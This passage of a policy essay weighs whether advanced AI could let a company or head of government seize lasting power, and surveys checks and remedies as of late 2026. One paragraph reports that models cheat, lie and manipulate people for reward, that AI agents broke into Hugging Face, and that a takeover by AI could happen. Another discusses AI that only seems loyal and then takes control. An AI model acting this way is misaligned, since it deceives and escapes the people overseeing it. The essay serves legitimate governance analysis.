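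These figures rest almost entirely on judgement. nonplus gives wide ranges and describes the numbers as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Splitting a question into parts can expose inconsistencies, but it does not supply evidence about any of the parts. Small disagreements about the parts also compound. Suppose a route needs three separate things to happen. Two well-informed people could easily disagree about whether each has a 40 or a 60 per cent chance, and the route's overall chance would then be 6 per cent on the lower estimate and 22 per cent on the higher.

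The 23 per cent estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and developers having solved alignment. Someone who sees only an even chance of both would halve it, to about 12 per cent. A group that controls humanity's future has also, almost by definition, kept its power for a long time. Durability is therefore partly built into the estimate, which cannot count as separate evidence for it.

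The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total. Heads of government already have armies, police and courts, while a company leader would have to acquire or neutralise them. If the ranking is right and heads of government are the larger risk, measures that only strengthen governments against AI companies address the smaller risk and could increase the larger one.

### Could a company overpower its government?

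Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that an AI company could gain that much power. She notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other in capability for the last couple of years, but worries that a few months could matter much more once AI does most of the work of improving AI. A three-month lead makes a company's systems about 19 per cent more capable than a rival's if some measure of capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

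A company that far ahead might have the only AI able to defend anyone against its own AI. The police and the army would then have to rely on its products, and if those products were built to serve the company first, the government would in effect be employing foreign agents. The company could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons. Cotra says all this depends on how suddenly progress speeds up. Competitors and governments would have time to react to a feedback loop that takes five years, but might not if it takes five months.

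So although the current gap of a few months is good evidence that no company could do this now, it is only weak evidence about what could happen during a period of much faster change. The measured gap may also understate the leader's advantage, because outsiders can compare only the models they are allowed to use. Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn.

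Open models, which anyone can download, make exclusive access harder to maintain. If a slightly weaker model is free, auditors, rival companies and small countries can use it to defend themselves. They still need chips to run it, though, and developers are least likely to release the most dangerous abilities. Theft may spread the technology faster. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in an interview described in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed releasing it, someone might well steal or leak it. A theft by a foreign government would end the company's exclusive access without giving the public any say.

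Governments also have great power over these companies. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns even 1 per cent of the world's income, while the largest national economy earns nearly a quarter. *AI #196*, a newsletter from late November 2026, says that President Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as head of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, after a steep fall in the stock market. But a court ruled against the Pentagon when it tried to punish Anthropic.

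State power is a good reason to doubt that a company will rule alone, but it doesn't show that control will stay widely shared. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering the state, with the executive branch deciding in detail what the AI should value. Control would then pass from one narrow group to another that has an army.

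### Losing influence without a coup

Hadshar thinks slower changes could be just as dangerous as a deliberate seizure of power. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she described a future United States that still holds elections, but where small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so people vote for whoever promises the most generous state payments, and they are content because they are getting richer. A few very wealthy people decide foreign policy and investment.

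This story depends partly on the public coming to understand less. Hadshar expects events to move so fast that people will have to let AI filter their information, even if they distrust the AI. She worries less about the average voter than about journalists and judges, who check powerful people more directly and will need the same filters.

Whether advanced AI would prolong a narrow group's control also depends on inequality. Today, a billionaire who wants something done has to find skilled people willing to do it, and large organisations become difficult to manage. With advanced AI, the same money could buy millions of extra AI workers almost at once, provided there were enough chips to run them. Everyone else would lose the leverage of withholding their labour, as Petrograd's unemployed workers had by the summer of 1918.

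People can have political influence without working. Governments court pensioners, for example, because they vote. But votes protect people only while elections decide who governs, and Hadshar doubts that they will continue to. In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), the political researcher Moritz von Knebel also argues that modern democracy grew out of unusual conditions that may not last.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone trying to take it. It argues that economies and states have served human interests because they needed human participation, and that as AI becomes cheaper and better, competition will push companies and governments to use fewer people. Companies that profit from this will have more money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues believe the loss of control could become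 irreversible.

If the theory of gradual disempowerment is right, there may be no narrow group in control at the end. Owners and managers who slow their companies down would have a strong incentive to step aside. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives only its author's views, leaves open whether a few people would keep extraordinary power over everyone else or the owners would lose control along with the rest. The theory is therefore a reason to fear for democracy, but it only partly supports the claim that AI would keep a particular group in power.

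### Could control last indefinitely?

Some researchers think AI could make an institution's control last forever, which they call lock-in. Hadshar points out that past dictatorships had rivals. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union had to compete with visibly richer countries. A government that ruled the whole world would have no such rivals. Even without a world government, several powers might use AI to enforce a permanent division of resources among themselves, though Hadshar says it is unclear whether this will be technically possible.

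The most detailed argument for lock-in is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They start from the problem of succession: founders die, their heirs want different things, and no one can tell from a written constitution what the founders would have wanted in a new situation. An AI system could store a detailed record of the founders' aims, make many copies of it and compare the copies to correct any that had changed. It could also answer new questions as the founders would have. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see no obvious reason why an institution with such systems would end for millions of years if the systems also controlled enough force to defeat every opponent.

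This would remove one weakness that Levitsky and Way found in revolutionary regimes, the loss of the founding generation. 80,000 Hours adds that rulers with an AI advantage would probably use it to entrench themselves further, so the risk of losing power might fall each year instead of rising with age.

The claim that control could last forever is much stronger than the claim that it could last longer. If control has the same 1 per cent chance of ending every year, it has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a thousand years. Even at 0.1 per cent a year, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Permanent control therefore requires a yearly risk very close to zero, including the risk from faults that nobody has thought of. The argument that AI could replace many of a ruler's essential supporters makes longer control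 plausible, but it doesn't come close to showing that the risk would be that low.

### Chips, electricity and obedience

AI may replace some essential supporters, but it also creates new ones. A ruler who relies on machines needs chips, power stations and people who can do repairs. A handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips, using equipment that only one Dutch company can supply. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to buying enormous amounts of computing, so both have to keep their suppliers and investors willing to deal with them.

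This dependence limits a company more than a state. A government can seize the data centres and power stations on its own territory, as the Bolsheviks took over grain stores, but it cannot seize a factory abroad without a war. Old chips would keep working if a ruler lost access to new ones, so the ruler's capacity would decline over years rather than collapse suddenly. Robots might eventually do the mining, building and repairs. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, although robots would still have to improve greatly to match people at every task.

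AI systems may also disobey their owners. In three lectures in November 2026, Christiano explained that current training rewards models for high scores, and that they increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them (*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). When developers punish cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. He noted that the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July acted almost as they would in an attempted takeover, except that they did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take full control. He thinks an AI takeover would be about as likely as not if developers built AI as fast as they could.

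A group that replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems it cannot trust still depends on essential supporters. It roughly understands the motives of soldiers and officials, but it may misread those of the AI systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar agree that a leader might stage a coup with AI that only seemed loyal, and then lose power to it. The leader would hold control only briefly, but the public would not regain it. The estimate by nonplus leaves out such cases because it assumes that developers have solved alignment.

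AI could also make narrow control less secure, even if it works as intended. Hadshar suggests that it might help large numbers of people coordinate much faster, so a majority could push more effectively for its interests. A machine reliably trained to follow the law would also refuse every illegal order, including those a soldier might be too frightened to refuse. The effect depends largely on who sets the training goals and whether anyone outside the group can check them.

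### Outside checks at the end of 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the accord leaves the audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone. The accord may improve practice at companies that were already willing, and it gives critics a standard to cite. But although Trump called it "morally binding", a board that ignored it would face no legal penalty, and at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can choose the whole board himself.

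The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, take the model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined $1.5 billion, though losing its European customers would probably worry it more. But the act applies to developers mainly through what they sell in Europe, so the Commission has little power over a system that an American company uses only at home. The act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

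American state laws rely more on disclosure than on audits. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn of dangers. Developers must also summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. California does not require an independent audit, and its largest fine is $1 million per violation. OpenAI took in that much about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The public can learn through these laws that something has gone wrong, and the publicity may hurt a company more than the fine. But the laws give states no general power to stop a dangerous model before its developer uses it.

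None of these checks does much to restrain a head of government. State laws cannot restrict how the president commands the armed forces, the European rules exempt defence, and the accord depends on a president who may himself want AI that obeys him. In the United States, the remaining checks on the president are Congress and the courts.

### Who would have to adopt the remedies?

Most of the proposed remedies need the consent of the people they would restrain.

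| Remedy | Who would have to adopt it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to refuse to help with a coup | Developers, or legislatures that compel them | Officials may disagree about what is legal |
| Check models for hidden loyalties | Developers and outside auditors | Auditors need full access and strong AI of their own |
| Sell any model that a company uses internally | Legislatures | Buyers would get its dangerous abilities too |
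| Buy military AI from several companies | Defence ministries and the legislatures that fund them | Higher costs and less compatible equipment |
| Stop any one person from commanding enough military AI for a coup | Legislatures | Heads of government may resist |

Forethought proposes all of these except selling internal models, which Cotra suggests. Her other suggestion is that companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that stop even the chief executive from secretly changing this. A third party would have to verify both.

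Cotra's sales rule would have barred Anthropic from using Mythos itself in April 2026 unless it also sold the model to anyone who wanted it, even though other companies had not yet fixed their software. A narrower rule could give early access to courts, legislatures and safety institutes, which would reduce a company's private lead without giving criminals the model. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust are the closest existing internal checks, but neither gives outsiders access to the models.

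Dario Amodei published five principles for legislation on 30 November 2026. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, he would require companies to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it. Government agencies, or testing organisations they license, would examine the model, and the government could block internal use as well as sales. He also proposes limiting how fast AI may improve itself. Hot Air suspects that Anthropic's friends would end up doing the testing. Congress could reduce this risk by barring evaluators with financial or family ties to a developer, and the suspicion is no reason to leave internal models untested. Amodei's proposals would cover the internal systems that European and state law mostly miss. They would also let the executive branch block any leading developer's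 models, a power a president could use against companies that displeased him.

Hadshar recognises that her recommendations have this problem. Government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power but may help officials who want to abuse theirs. Audits for hidden loyalties could also stop a well-meaning company from keeping a secret way to switch off its systems if a president misused them. That is a poor reason to allow hidden controls, since the public would have to trust the company's intentions without knowing the controls existed. But she is right more generally that a measure can move power from one narrow group to another without spreading it.

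Forethought's publications differ on how far governments should take charge. *AGI and World Government* tentatively prefers a government-led project if the first AI to match humans in general ability could make its owners a world government. It argues that company boards were not designed to govern political power, and that a chief executive might outwit a board or collude with it. *AI-Enabled Coups* advises against centralizing all development in one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. A government could follow both recommendations by leading without closing down every competitor, but that would be hard to maintain in a national emergency. Amodei told CBS in September that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, and he suggested joint oversight by several elected governments. He expected that to take years, according to Obsolete's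 *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*.

Timing is a difficulty for all the proposals. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some agreements to share power are possible only before AI progress accelerates, and that governments should settle policies on data centres and the chip supply chain now. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think even powerful people have a reason to agree early, because none of them can be sure who will be ahead later. This reasoning works best while several companies are closely matched and control of governments still changes hands. It will appeal less to someone who is confident of winning.

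The proposal to buy military AI from several companies depends least on the goodwill of those it restrains. Congress controls the defence budget and could make this a condition of funding. A president could still veto the bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto.
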